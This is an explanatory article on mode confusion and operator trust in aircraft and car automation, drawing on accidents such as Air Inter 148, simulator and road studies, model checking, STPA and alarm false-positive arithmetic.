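The evidence for mode confusion is weaker in the crash of Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320 that hit a mountain near Strasbourg on the night of 20 January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the crew had planned to land from one direction but accepted the opposite one to avoid a delay when they were already close to the start of the approach. RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* gives their rate of descent as 3,300 feet a minute, compared with a normal rate of about 800.

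On the A320, pilots used the same selector to set a descent in either of two modes. The number they entered was an angle in degrees in flight path angle mode and a rate in feet per minute in vertical speed mode, where the display showed only the thousands and hundreds. Sarter and Woods noted that this was dangerous because the two kinds of target look almost the same on the display, although pilots say them aloud quite differently.

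The numbers show how much the difference matters. Suppose an aircraft is moving over the ground at 140 knots, or about 14,200 feet a minute, and its pilot wants to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The rate of descent is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the angle:

14,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 820 feet a minute

If the pilot enters the digits 33 while the selector is in vertical speed mode, the aircraft descends at 3,300 feet a minute, four times as fast as it would with the same digits in flight path angle mode. Both figures closely match the Air Inter descent, so mode confusion is a plausible explanation, though the match cannot show what the pilots believed.

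In the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the French commission of investigation did not reach a definitive explanation for the descent. It concluded that the design of the vertical mode controls "could have contributed" to the accident (quoted by the Aviation Safety Network), and it did not rule out a failure of the control unit. FlightGlobal likewise writes that the investigation found signs that the crew may have confused the two modes, and that Airbus later revised the display. Other accounts overstate the evidence. Rosenkrans, for example, quotes a research website that presents the confusion as fact.

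The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted the crew to the mountain. Flight International reports that French rules did not require one and that Air Inter had chosen not to install it because it produced many false alarms. The airline's distrust of these warnings may have removed the crew's last chance to discover that they had misread the automation's mode.

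### Is mode confusion just pilot error?

A sceptic might call "mode confusion" a euphemism for pilot error, because the display showed the active mode, the pilots were responsible for reading it, and thousands of other crews flew the same aircraft safely. Woods and Sarter heard similar views from designers, who said the system had "performed as designed" or blamed erratic human behaviour. The Asiana accident gives this view some support, since the crew failed to monitor not only their modes but also their airspeed.

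A mode error is an error by the operator, but there is still dispute over whether the main cause is the individual or the situation the design creates. If the main cause were careless or incompetent pilots, mode errors should be uncommon among qualified pilots and should depend more on who is flying than on what the automation is doing.

The evidence mostly suggests the opposite. The sixteen pilots who left out the autothrottle disconnection were a large majority of an experienced group. Rosenkrans also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered uncommanded changes in the vertical mode. Eleven of the twelve pilots deviated significantly from their intended path, even though the display showed each change normally.

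In a more direct comparison, Mauro and colleagues gave airline pilots written descriptions of surprising events in which the automation had worked properly, and asked what had caused them. They analysed 178 questionnaires, and each pilot saw three of the five events. When an aircraft flew through the radio beam that should have lined it up with the runway, 83% of pilots explained it correctly. The figure was 49% for the altitude capture problem, and only 21% for an aircraft that missed the altitude limits in a programmed descent. Flying through the beam was easy to understand because a pilot flying by hand would face the same difficulty when approaching it too fast or at too sharp an angle. The programmed descent depended on calculations that pilots could not see.

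Neither rank nor flying hours were related to the quality of the pilots' explanations, even though the captains had flown 10,854 hours on average and the first officers 2,418. This suggests that misunderstanding the automation is not limited to weak or inexperienced pilots.

But these pilots may have had more in common than the design. If an airline teaches all its pilots the same incomplete account of a mode, they may all make the same mistake, and better teaching might be enough to prevent it. The NTSB's criticism of both the documentation and the training at Asiana is consistent with this. Mauro and colleagues also found that pilots varied considerably in every event except the overshoot, and could not explain the variation by experience or training. Some people evidently understand these systems much better than others. Writing an explanation at a desk is also different from catching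 a mode change in flight.

Incident reports show how pilots' actions and their circumstances can combine to cause an automation surprise. Trippe and Mauro could identify the trigger in 213 of their reports, and in 66% of these it was something the pilots had done. In about half of those cases, however, the pilots were trying to follow a controller's instruction, and in another fifth they were coping with an equipment problem. In only about 18% of the 213 did a pilot's action lead to the surprise with no outside prompt. Pilots wrote these reports voluntarily, so the reports may present them more favorably than an independent investigator would. Even so, recording only "pilot error" would leave out the fact that a late instruction from the ground had made the error more likely.

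Scepticism about mode confusion is more justified when investigators infer the confusion from the error alone. It is circular to say that a crew chose the wrong descent rate because they were confused if the only evidence of their confusion is that they chose the wrong rate. Investigators need separate evidence of what the crew believed, such as their conversation in the cockpit or their answers to questions. Sarter and Woods had such evidence because they could ask their pilots what would happen next. The investigators of Air Inter 148 had to leave open whether its crew was confused.

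## Finding mode confusion in a design and in use

Evaluators can look for mode confusion before anyone uses a machine by comparing its rules with what an operator is likely to believe about them. Once the machine is in use, they can check whether operators know what mode it is in. Analyzing the rules can cover sequences of events too rare to turn up in a test, but it cannot measure how often people get confused, so a thorough evaluation needs both methods.

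### Comparing the machine with the operator's idea of it

An engineer can describe a machine's modes as a set of states, with rules for how each input changes the state. An analyst can describe the operator's understanding in the same form, run the two models together, and look for inputs after which they disagree. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, describe how Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann combine the two models and search for pairs of states that indicate confusion. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, compares the two models by computer.

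An invented cruise control with three modes shows how the comparison works. When it is off, the driver controls the speed and the car has no stored speed. When it is active, the car holds a stored speed and slows down for traffic ahead. When it is suspended, the driver controls the speed but the car keeps the stored speed in memory. Set stores the current speed and activates the system. The brake suspends it, Cancel turns it off and erases the stored speed, and Resume reactivates it if a speed is stored.

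| State of the car | After Set | After Brake | After Cancel | After Resume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Active | Off | Off | Off |
| Active | Active | Suspended | Off | Active |
| Suspended | Active | Suspended | Off | Active |

The driver's previous car had a Cancel button that only suspended the system, and she assumes this one does the same. Her version of the table differs in two cells. She expects Cancel to suspend an active system and to leave a suspended system suspended.

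To compare the two, the analyst starts with the car off and the driver believing that it is off. The analyst then applies each input to both tables, writes down the resulting pair of states, and repeats this for every new pair until no new pairs appear. The table below lists the car's actual state first and the driver's belief second.

| Car / driver's belief | After Set | After Brake | After Cancel | After Resume |
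| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off / off | Active / active | Off / off | Off / off | Off / off |
| Active / active | Active / active | Suspended / suspended | Off / suspended | Active / active |
| Suspended / suspended | Active / active | Suspended / suspended | Off / suspended | Active / active |
| Off / suspended | Active / active | Off / suspended | Off / suspended | Off / active |
| Off / active | Active / active | Off / suspended | Off / suspended | Off / active |

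Three states and three beliefs make nine pairs, but only these five can occur. In "off / suspended", the driver is wrong but can't notice it from how the car drives, because she controls the speed in both states. In "off / active", she thinks the car is holding its speed and will slow down for traffic, but it will do neither.

The table also yields a rule that covers every sequence, however long. The car and the driver disagree whenever she has pressed Cancel since she last pressed Set. The disagreement becomes dangerous when such a sequence ends with Resume. The shortest dangerous sequence is Set, Cancel, Resume. Of the 256 possible sequences of four inputs, nine end dangerously. Four of them consist of any input followed by Set, Cancel, Resume. The other five start with Set and end with Resume, and have one of these pairs in between:

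- Cancel, Brake
- Cancel, Cancel
- Cancel, Resume
- Brake, Cancel
- Resume, Cancel

In the shortest sequence, the driver's belief becomes wrong at the second input, but the car does what she expects until the third. Bredereke and Lankenau illustrate a similar delay with an abstract machine that has four modes and a user who knows of only three. The user loses track at the second input, and the machine's output first differs from what the user expects at the fourth. The delay could be even longer on the road. If the driver presses Resume on a gentle downhill slope, the car may keep its speed anyway, and she may discover her mistake only when the car ahead brakes.

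Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, used a description of states and transitions to explain an incident in which Degani was the driver. On a rainy night he set his cruise control to 40 miles an hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at about 60 for some ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. He left the highway and took his foot off the pedal, planning to coast down the exit ramp. Just below 40, the cruise control took over again and the car jolted forward. He lost control as the car sped into an empty intersection.

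Degani had forgotten what he had done, but the analysis also found a fault in the design. The controls looked the same whether a driver had only switched the system on or had also set a speed and then overridden it with the accelerator. When he lifted his foot, the car would keep slowing down in the first case, but the cruise control would take over at 40 in the second. Even a driver who fully understood the system would have had to remember what he had pressed to know which would happen. An evaluator should therefore check the displays as well as the rules, because the operator needs to be able to distinguish states that respond differently to the same event. In the invented cruise control, "off" and "suspended" respond differently to Resume, so they should not look the same.

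### Searching every sequence by computer

An analyst can work through nine pairs by hand, but real systems quickly become too large for that. A car with ten functions that each have three states has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations of states. Pairing each combination with every combination the driver might believe the car is in gives about 3.5 billion pairs. In model checking, a computer does the search. The analyst writes down the states, the rules and a condition that should always hold. The program applies the rules in different orders until it has covered every reachable state or found one that breaks the condition. If it finds one, it prints the events that led there.

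Rushby demonstrated this on an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators of two related airliners, the DC-9 and the MD-88. A controller had cleared one crew to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet as the target, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, the function that levels the aircraft off. Near the target, the autopilot began to level off, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode. Because capture was no longer armed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft flew through its target. He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

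The captain's explanation was wrong, because capture had armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign was the disappearance of a label from one window of a display.

To reproduce the problem, Rushby needed to track only three things: which of four climb or level-flight modes the autopilot was in, whether capture was armed, and whether the pilot thought the aircraft would stop climbing at the target. He assumed the pilot believes that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target or the pilot disarms it. The condition was that the pilot should expect the aircraft to stop at the target if and only if capture was armed or the autopilot was already levelling off. The program found that, under Rushby's rules, this condition could fail after three events: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft comes near the target, and the pilot selects a different way of climbing.

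Rushby left out the actual altitudes and speeds, which keeps the number of states small. But the program may then also check impossible sequences, such as an aircraft reaching its target before coming near it. These can cause false alarms, which the analyst removes by adding detail. The simplification doesn't hide faults of this kind, because the simplified machine can still do everything the detailed one can.

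The method's main advantage over simulator trials is that it covers more scenarios. Test pilots fly a limited number, and they might never adjust the climb during the short time when the autopilot is levelling off. But the result depends on how accurately the machine is described. Rushby writes that he did not know whether his rules matched the real autopilot, so his work shows that the method can find such a fault but does not verify the MD-88's design.

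The search also does not show whether real timing makes a sequence likely. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined model checking with a simulation that runs through time, aiming to find automation surprises early in design.

### Working back from a possible accident

System Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts with the harm that people want to prevent. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system, and asks when taking an action, not taking it, or taking it at the wrong time would be unsafe. The analyst then asks why a controller, human or automatic, might behave that way. One possible reason is that the controller has an incorrect model of the system's state.

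Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, adapted STPA to find the sources of such beliefs and to write requirements that would remove them. They applied it to the autopilot of the Boeing 777, the type of aircraft in the Asiana accident. For the invented cruise control, the reasoning might go like this:

1. It is unsafe for the driver not to brake when she is closing in on a slower car and the cruise control is off.
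2. She might fail to brake because she believes that the cruise control is active and will slow the car.
3. She might believe this because she pressed Resume and saw no sign that it had no effect.
4. The car must therefore alert the driver whenever Resume has no effect.

Comparing the states would also have found this disagreement, but would have listed it with harmless ones. STPA focuses on disagreements that could hurt someone, and it can include causes outside the machine, such as what a salesperson told the driver. But the analyst has to think of the relevant action and belief, whereas an exhaustive search tries even sequences that nobody would have thought of. The Boeing example shows how to use the adapted method, but not that it finds more problems than the alternatives.

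### The result depends on the assumed beliefs

All of these methods depend on the beliefs that the analyst attributes to the operator. Suppose a man buys the same car as the woman who misunderstood the Cancel button. In his old car, touching the brake turned the cruise control off, and he thinks that Brake and Cancel both do that in the new one. Set, Cancel, Resume causes him no trouble, because he correctly believes that the system is off. But if he presses Set, Brake, Resume, perhaps touching Resume by accident, the car accelerates to its stored speed while he still thinks the system is off. An analyst would have to consider both drivers' beliefs to find both problem sequences.

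Rushby accepts that analysts cannot directly observe an operator's mental model. He argues that they can use plausible models, drawn from training materials or suggested by human factors specialists, because they are looking for designs that make mistakes likely and do not need to describe any particular person's mind. This is reasonable if analysts treat a disagreement between such a model and the machine as a warning. Finding no disagreement is much weaker evidence that a design is safe, because the search covers only the models that the analyst tried.

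Bredereke and Lankenau point out that mental models are also unstable. People learn and forget, and during a task they use only the knowledge they think is relevant. Bredereke and Lankenau still consider imperfect descriptions of these models worth having, because a confusion found in one may well occur in other people. An evaluator is more likely to find confusions by running the comparison with several sets of beliefs. These can come from the manual, from asking users before they try the machine what they think each control does, and from looking at how their previous machines worked.

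### What drivers do on the road

Most studies of mode awareness in drivers use the SAE levels. The studies below do not include levels 4 and 5, at which the car does not rely on a driver to take over.

| SAE level | What the car does | What the driver does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises all the time |
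| 3 | Drives itself under certain conditions | May look away, but takes over on request |

In 2020, Wilson and colleagues reported on 21 people who drove a Level 2 car on a public highway. Many switched the automation off by accident because they had trouble with the physical controls. Some then believed it was still on when they were responsible for the driving. According to Kim and colleagues, these drivers often noticed a mode change from the car's speed rather than its display, for example when the car failed to slow down as they expected. Drivers could miss an unintended disengagement even when a sound accompanied the visual signal. These disengagements occurred early in the trials, so practice may reduce them.

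The Tesla drivers in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* made similar mistakes. The researchers counted a mode confusion when a driver said the car was in one mode while it was in another. They counted five in about eight hours of driving, among four of the twelve drivers. Each time, the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off. One man wanted to see whether the car would leave the motorway by itself. He moved the wheel slightly, which turned Autopilot off without his noticing, and he kept his hands hovering beside the wheel. When the car did not take the exit, he took hold of the wheel again and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it."

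Five confusions in eight hours is about 0.6 an hour, but this figure is a poor guide to ordinary driving. The experimenters prompted drivers to hand over and take back control at certain points, which probably produced more mode changes than usual. They also had to rely on what drivers said, so they could have missed drivers who were mistaken about the mode but said nothing.

In Kim and colleagues' study of sixteen drivers in Gothenburg, the car also offered Level 3 on certain stretches of the route. *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) identifies the Level 2 system as Volvo's Pilot Assist, so drivers' mistakes with it involved a real product and not just an experimenter's imitation.

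| What the researchers observed | Times | Drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver switched Level 2 off unintentionally | 6 | 3 |
| Driver took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Driver kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Driver was unsure of the mode after a request to take over from Level 3 | 3 | 3 |

The drivers who switched Level 2 off by accident eventually noticed that it was off, but did not understand why, and some did it again. The researchers also saw 19 attempts to switch on Level 3 where it was not available. It is unclear how many drivers made them, because the article's text gives four and a table gives fifteen.

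The three drivers who were unsure of the mode after a take-over request are the clearest cases of confusion, because they described it themselves. One of them said, "I was not exactly clear on what kind of mode I was in." Two had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had used before Level 3, but it returned to manual driving. A driver with this expectation might take the wheel and still leave the speed to a system that is no longer running. However, an earlier survey by Kim and others found that drivers tended to expect manual driving after such a request. Drivers evidently expect different things from the same transition, so an analyst should not assume that they all expect the same mode.

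All three confusions occurred at a driver's first take-over request, so their rate depends heavily on how one calculates it. The route included four planned requests in each direction, or 128 for all sixteen drivers. The rate was three in 16, or 19%, at the first request and zero in the 112 that followed. Across all 128 requests it was 2.3%, and across about twelve hours of driving it was 0.25 an hour. These rates are based on only three confusions and on the assumption that every planned request took place, but they suggest that an average over the whole drive can hide a serious problem for newcomers.

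Having more modes may itself make confusion more likely. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues (2018), in which people made more mode errors when they alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when they had only Level 2.

### Why behaviour alone is ambiguous

Drivers who take their hands off the wheel in Level 2 may think they are in Level 3, but there are other explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that some had not understood the instructions and that others were testing the car. In two of the eleven cases, the driver's hands hovered close to the wheel, which looks more like a test than a mistake. Using Level 3 may also have made drivers trust the car more, so they let go of the wheel even though they knew they were back in Level 2.

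A driver's behaviour does not reliably show whether they know which mode the car is in. Plum and Shi's *Raising Awareness for Confusion* gives the example of a driver who answers a text message from their spouse in a Level 2 car. The driver may wrongly believe that the car is driving itself, or may know the mode and decide that the message matters more. A driver who is wrong about the mode may also behave correctly, keeping their hands on the wheel out of habit or because the car prompts them to. Plum and Shi know of no established standard measure of mode awareness in drivers, and they recommend combining several kinds of evidence.

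The same ambiguity makes mode confusion hard to establish after a crash. Mohammad and colleagues write that mode confusion has been associated with fatal crashes, and cite a 2024 publication by the American road-safety regulator. Such an association is weaker than a finding about what a particular driver believed. A car's log might show that the steering assistance switched off four seconds before the car left its lane, and that the driver did not steer. The log would look the same whether the driver thought the assistance was still on or was looking at a phone.

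Distraction can also cause a crash when the driver knows which mode the car is in. According to *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, the regulator attributed the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida to prolonged distraction. As in aircraft accidents, investigators need separate evidence of what the driver believed. Even an interview is imperfect, because a driver who faces blame has a reason to say that the car misled them.

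### Why asking drivers in general is not enough

Surveyed drivers seem much more certain which mode their car is in than the road studies suggest. Of the 645 Level 2 users who answered Nordhoff and colleagues' question, 59% strongly agreed and 30% agreed that they always know when their car is in partially automated mode. The average response was 4.42 out of 5.

The choice of participants may explain part of the difference. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited at Tesla charging stations, through owners' clubs and online forums, and among employees of Toyota Motor Europe. Many of these people probably had far more practice and interest than someone on a 45-minute drive in an unfamiliar car. If confusion mostly occurs in the first few encounters, experienced owners could be right that it rarely happens to them.

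But the question misses errors that drivers never discovered, and it is too coarse to pick up occasional ones. A commuter whose car changes mode 20 times a day might know the new mode after 99 of every 100 changes. She could sensibly agree that she always knows the mode, even though she would mistake it about once every working week.

In Mohammad and colleagues' survey, owners' confidence did not always match their accuracy on the simpler question of which functions their car has. Owners were wrong more often about lane keeping than about adaptive cruise control, yet slightly more of them were very or fully confident of their answer about lane keeping (77.5%, compared with 73.4% for cruise control). Within each system, more confident owners were more often right, so confidence is some evidence of accuracy, but it cannot replace checking what the car actually has.

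The predicted share of owners who knew that they had lane keeping rose from about 61% for cars of model year 2021 to over 90% for model year 2025. Carmakers and dealers may have become better at explaining the equipment, but owners who simply assumed that a new car has everything would also have answered correctly, because every car in the sample was supposed to have both systems. For the same reason, the study could not detect drivers who believe they have a system that their car lacks. That mistake may be more dangerous than not knowing about a system the car does have, because the driver could wait for the missing system to act.

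People who were both unsure and wrong were especially likely to say they had never tried the system or had no information about it. An evaluator should therefore start by asking drivers which functions their car has, since a driver who does not know a function exists cannot keep track of its modes.

### A freeze-and-ask test

A more direct test is to stop the task without warning, ask the operator about the mode, and compare the answer with the machine's log. Researchers have long used similar interruptions in simulators to study situation awareness. The test captures the operator's belief at a known moment, before the consequences of a mistake have had time to correct it. An evaluator could run it as follows:

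1. Set the machine to log its mode, the time and cause of every mode change, and everything the operator does.
2. Choose the moments to freeze in advance. Most should fall shortly after a mode change, and a few during steady operation so that a freeze does not give away that something has changed. Include changes that the operator commands, changes that are side effects of another action, and changes that the machine makes on its own.
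3. Freeze the simulator and blank all the displays, so that the operator cannot look up the answer.
4. Ask which mode is active, what will change it next, and what the operator has to do in the meantime. Allow "I don't know" as an answer.
5. Compare the answers with the log and with the machine's rules, and record wrong answers separately from "I don't know".

The two kinds of answer are worth separating because an operator who knows he is unsure has a reason to check the display, while one who is confidently wrong does not. In Bredereke and Lankenau's terms, a machine's behaviour cannot contradict the expectations of a user who knows that he does not know what it will do.

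Asking about the next change identifies people who can name the mode but do not understand it. Suppose a driver correctly says that lane centring is on but adds that it will stay on until she presses the button. If a nudge of the wheel also cancels it, her next mode error is likely to come when she nudges the wheel and assumes that lane centring is still on.

The evaluator should report errors both per transition and per hour. The share of wrong answers after each kind of mode change shows which changes operators miss. The number of errors per hour shows how much confusion to expect in use. Dividing the wrong answers by the hours of testing does not give this second figure, because the evaluator decided how many freezes to include. It has to come from how often each change occurs in normal use:

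expected errors per hour = the sum, over all kinds of change, of (changes per hour × share of wrong answers)

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Kind of mode change | Changes per hour in normal use | Wrong answers | Expected errors per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver presses the button | 6 | 1% | 0.06 |
| A nudge of the wheel cancels the steering | 2 | 20% | 0.40 |
| The car loses the lane markings and stops steering | 1 | 30% | 0.30 |
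| All changes | 9 | 8.4% | 0.76 |

Drivers are most likely to miss the mode change when the car loses the lane markings, but nudges of the wheel cause more errors in total because they happen twice as often. If the carmaker halved the number of nudges that cancel the steering, the error rate for each nudge would stay at 20%, but total errors would fall to 0.56 an hour. An evaluator needs errors per hour to see the full improvement and errors per transition to know which signal to fix.

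The evaluator should also vary the delay between the mode change and the freeze. If 20% of drivers are wrong about the mode after five seconds and 2% after thirty, most of those who were wrong at first correct themselves within thirty seconds. Whether that is quick enough depends on how soon the car could leave its lane.

A small test that finds no errors is weak evidence that the design is safe. If 16 drivers each answer one question correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 drivers, the limit falls to about 3%. Repeated answers from the same driver add less information, because someone who understands a mode at one freeze will probably understand it at the next.

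Repeated freezes also teach people to watch the mode more closely than they normally would. The evaluator should therefore report the first freeze separately, which also shows how newcomers perform. On a public road, the evaluator cannot freeze the task or blank the displays. An experimenter in the passenger seat can only ask a short question when it is safe, and the question itself may prompt the driver to look at the displays. Road tests are therefore better for observing what drivers do and say unprompted, and simulator tests are better for finding out what they believe. When a driver names the wrong mode at a freeze and then acts as that mode would require, the evaluator has good evidence of both the confusion and the error it caused.

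## Finding out whether operators trust the automation too little or too much

An operator can know which mode the automation is in and still leave it off when it would help, or leave it running where it is likely to fail. Whether the operator trusts it too little or too much depends on how well it performs, so an evaluator has to measure the automation's performance as well as the operator's trust in it. For example, a trust rating of 3 out of 10 is too low if the automation almost never fails, but reasonable if it fails every day.

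### What trust rests on

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, sort the information that supports trust under three headings. For lane centring, they might look like this:

- Performance is what the automation does. The car has held its lane on every commute so far.
- Process is how the automation works. Cameras find the lane markings, and software steers between them.
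- Purpose is why the designers built it. They meant it for motorways.

A driver who has used lane centring only on well-marked motorways knows how well it works there, but he can't tell from that experience what it will do in roadworks. If he also knows that the system follows lane markings, he can predict that it will work poorly where the markings are missing or contradict each other.

People often have to decide whether to use a machine before they have seen it work. In experiments by Muir and Moray (1996), operators of a simulated plant read a description of what the automation was for and began with high trust in its purpose. Faith in the automation mattered most at first, then its dependability, and finally its predictability.

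Later experiments did not reproduce that order. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) repeated the plant experiment with twelve students, then with engineering students, and ran a version in a driving simulator. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust across these experiments. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2021 replication attempt by Lee and others as failed. These results weaken Lee and See's account less, because Lee and See argue that trust depends on whatever information people have and does not pass through fixed stages.

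### How trust falls and recovers

Much of the evidence on faults comes from a simulated pasteurization plant. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with it. Operators could use the plant's three automatic controllers or do the same work by hand, and they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

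In the first experiment, some faults were transient, so the automation soon worked normally again, and others were continuous. Either way, the effect on trust was spread over several trials. According to Lee and See, a simple equation describes this pattern fairly well. In each trial, trust closes a fixed fraction *k* of the gap between its present level and the level *L* at which it would eventually settle:

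new trust = old trust + k × (L − old trust)

Suppose an operator's trust starts at 80 out of 100, a fault lowers *L*, the level her trust would eventually reach, to 40, and *k* is one half. Her trust drops most on the first trial with the fault, to 60, then falls to 50 and 45 on the next two. If an engineer then repairs the fault and *L* returns to 80, her trust rises to 62.5, then about 71, then about 76. For several trials after the repair, she trusts the automation too little.

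The equation predicts that her trust will eventually return to almost 80, but in Lee and Moray's experiment trust did not recover fully. Lee and See suggest that this may be because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automation worked. The equation assumes that operators keep getting this evidence, but those who distrust the automation stop getting it when they switch to manual control. Jieun Lee's participants did regain trust after using the plant without errors, which is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

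Low trust in automation is more likely to persist when the automation carries out actions than when it supplies information. A driver who ignores lane departure warnings still hears them and can notice when they are right, whereas a driver who never switches on lane centring learns nothing about how it steers.

Lee and See cite experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error, so the size of a fault is a poor guide to how much trust operators will lose. Operators can learn to correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too little, but they can't do this if the pump sometimes delivers 3% too much and sometimes 3% too little. When a fault was continuous, trust fell until operators understood it and found a way to work around it. A fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

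In a study by Fox and Boehm-Davis (1998), people who started with unreliable automation trusted and used it less even after it improved. Several researchers have looked for a level of reliability below which trust collapses, but their estimates range from 60% to 90%. Lee and See conclude that no single threshold applies, because trust also depends on the timing and consequences of failures and on people's expectations. An evaluator therefore can't assume that 95% reliability is enough for operators to trust a system.

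### Self-confidence and the choice of manual control

Two operators may both rate their trust in the automation at 60, while one rates their own manual control at 80 and the other at 40. The first will probably work by hand and the second will probably use the automation. In Lee's second experiment, trust and self-confidence together corresponded to whether operators chose manual or automatic control. A statistical model that included both ratings over time and each person's general leaning towards one or the other accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. The relationship was the same in the third experiment, which used different faults.

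Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found a similar pattern in experiments on two newer tasks, managing a warehouse and identifying hostile ships. In both, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves.

People often misjudge their own ability, so their self-confidence is often a poor basis for choosing between manual control and automation. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) in which the automation reproduced each participant's own behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did. Participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation. Patton cites a study by Riley (1995) that found no correlation between how accurately people did a task by hand and how much they used the automation.

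The pasteurization experiments suggest that such misjudgements can be serious. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, examined what operators did before severe accidents in the simulated plant. Operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances made manual control difficult, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. Distrust is one possible reason. An operator struggling with manual control may also blame the disturbance and expect the automation to do no better, or may have no attention to spare to switch.

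### Alarms that people stop believing

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, say false alarms are a common cause of disuse. They attribute many of these alarms to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the hazard is.

Consider an alarm for a hazard that is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases. The alarm detects 99% of hazards and goes off by mistake in only 2% of safe cases, which sounds excellent. In 100,000 cases, it produces these results:

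| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No hazard | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms are true, or about 4.7%. If *p* is the share of cases with a hazard, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

With so few hazards, even a small false-alarm rate applies to a huge number of safe cases. If the designer can cut that rate from 2% to 0.1% without losing any detections, false alarms will fall from 1,998 to about 100, and about half of all alarms will be true. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) make the same argument about cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings from even a sensitive system will be false.

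An operator who hears 20 false alarms for every true one may become slow to respond, or stop responding. Lee and See describe experiments by Bliss and colleagues (1995) in which false alarms lengthened response times. A rumour exaggerating the alarms' accuracy counteracted this effect, so people were responding to their beliefs about the alarm as well as their experience of it. An airline can react in the same way, as Air Inter did when it decided not to fit ground proximity warnings because they gave many false alarms.

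The operator would be right to think that any particular alarm is probably false, but ignoring it may still be a mistake. The chance of a hazard is 0.1% before an alarm and 4.7% after one. Suppose checking an alarm takes £2 of the operator's time and always prevents the harm, and a missed hazard costs £10,000. Checking all 2,097 alarms would cost £4,194, while ignoring them all would cost £990,000, because 99 of them are for real hazards.

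If a missed hazard cost only £20, ignoring the alarms would cost £1,980 and be the better policy. The two policies cost the same when a missed hazard costs about £42, or 21 times as much as a check. So an operator can judge an alarm's reliability accurately and still rely on it too little. An evaluator therefore needs to know the costs as well as the share of alarms that are true.

Making an alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms, but it usually also makes the alarm miss more hazards. Suppose the setting with 0.1% false alarms detects 80 of the 100 hazards, while the more sensitive setting detects 99. If operators respond to 90% of alarms at the less sensitive setting and half at the more sensitive one, they will catch 72 hazards with the first and about 50 with the second, so the less sensitive alarm would prevent more accidents. These response rates are invented, and an evaluator would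 have to measure them for real operators.

Missed hazards affect how operators behave while the alarm is silent. Patton cites work by Dixon and colleagues (2007) in which people whose alarm often missed hazards looked at the underlying task more during these silent periods. An evaluator should therefore record how operators respond to an alarm separately from how much they check when there is none.

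### When low trust is not a cost

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens listed low operator trust among the costs of automation. Low trust is a cost only when operators rely on the automation less than its performance warrants. If the automation gives worse results than the operator would alone, low trust helps protect the system from those results.

Even a reliable, trusted aid may not be worth switching on, because it removes some work but adds the work of programming, engaging and disengaging it. In *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, Kirlik (1993) built a model with three features of the task and three of the aid, and used it to work out when a well-adapted operator would use the aid and when they would do better without it.

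A much simpler calculation than Kirlik's illustrates the idea. Suppose an autopilot saves the pilot 10 seconds of attention for every minute it is on, but takes 40 seconds to program and 10 seconds to disengage. It must stay on for five minutes to make up those 50 seconds. A pilot who expects new instructions in three minutes should fly by hand, however much she trusts the autopilot.

Kirlik showed that ignoring an aid can be rational, but not that any particular operator has a good reason for doing so. Starting some sessions with the aid already programmed and running can help show why operators ignore it. If operators who normally ignore it now leave it on, the effort of setting it up probably put them off. If they switch it off, they probably distrust it or prefer to do the work themselves. Lee and See mention that operators also sometimes accept worse results for a while to learn how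 a system behaves, so an odd choice of control doesn't necessarily mean misplaced trust.

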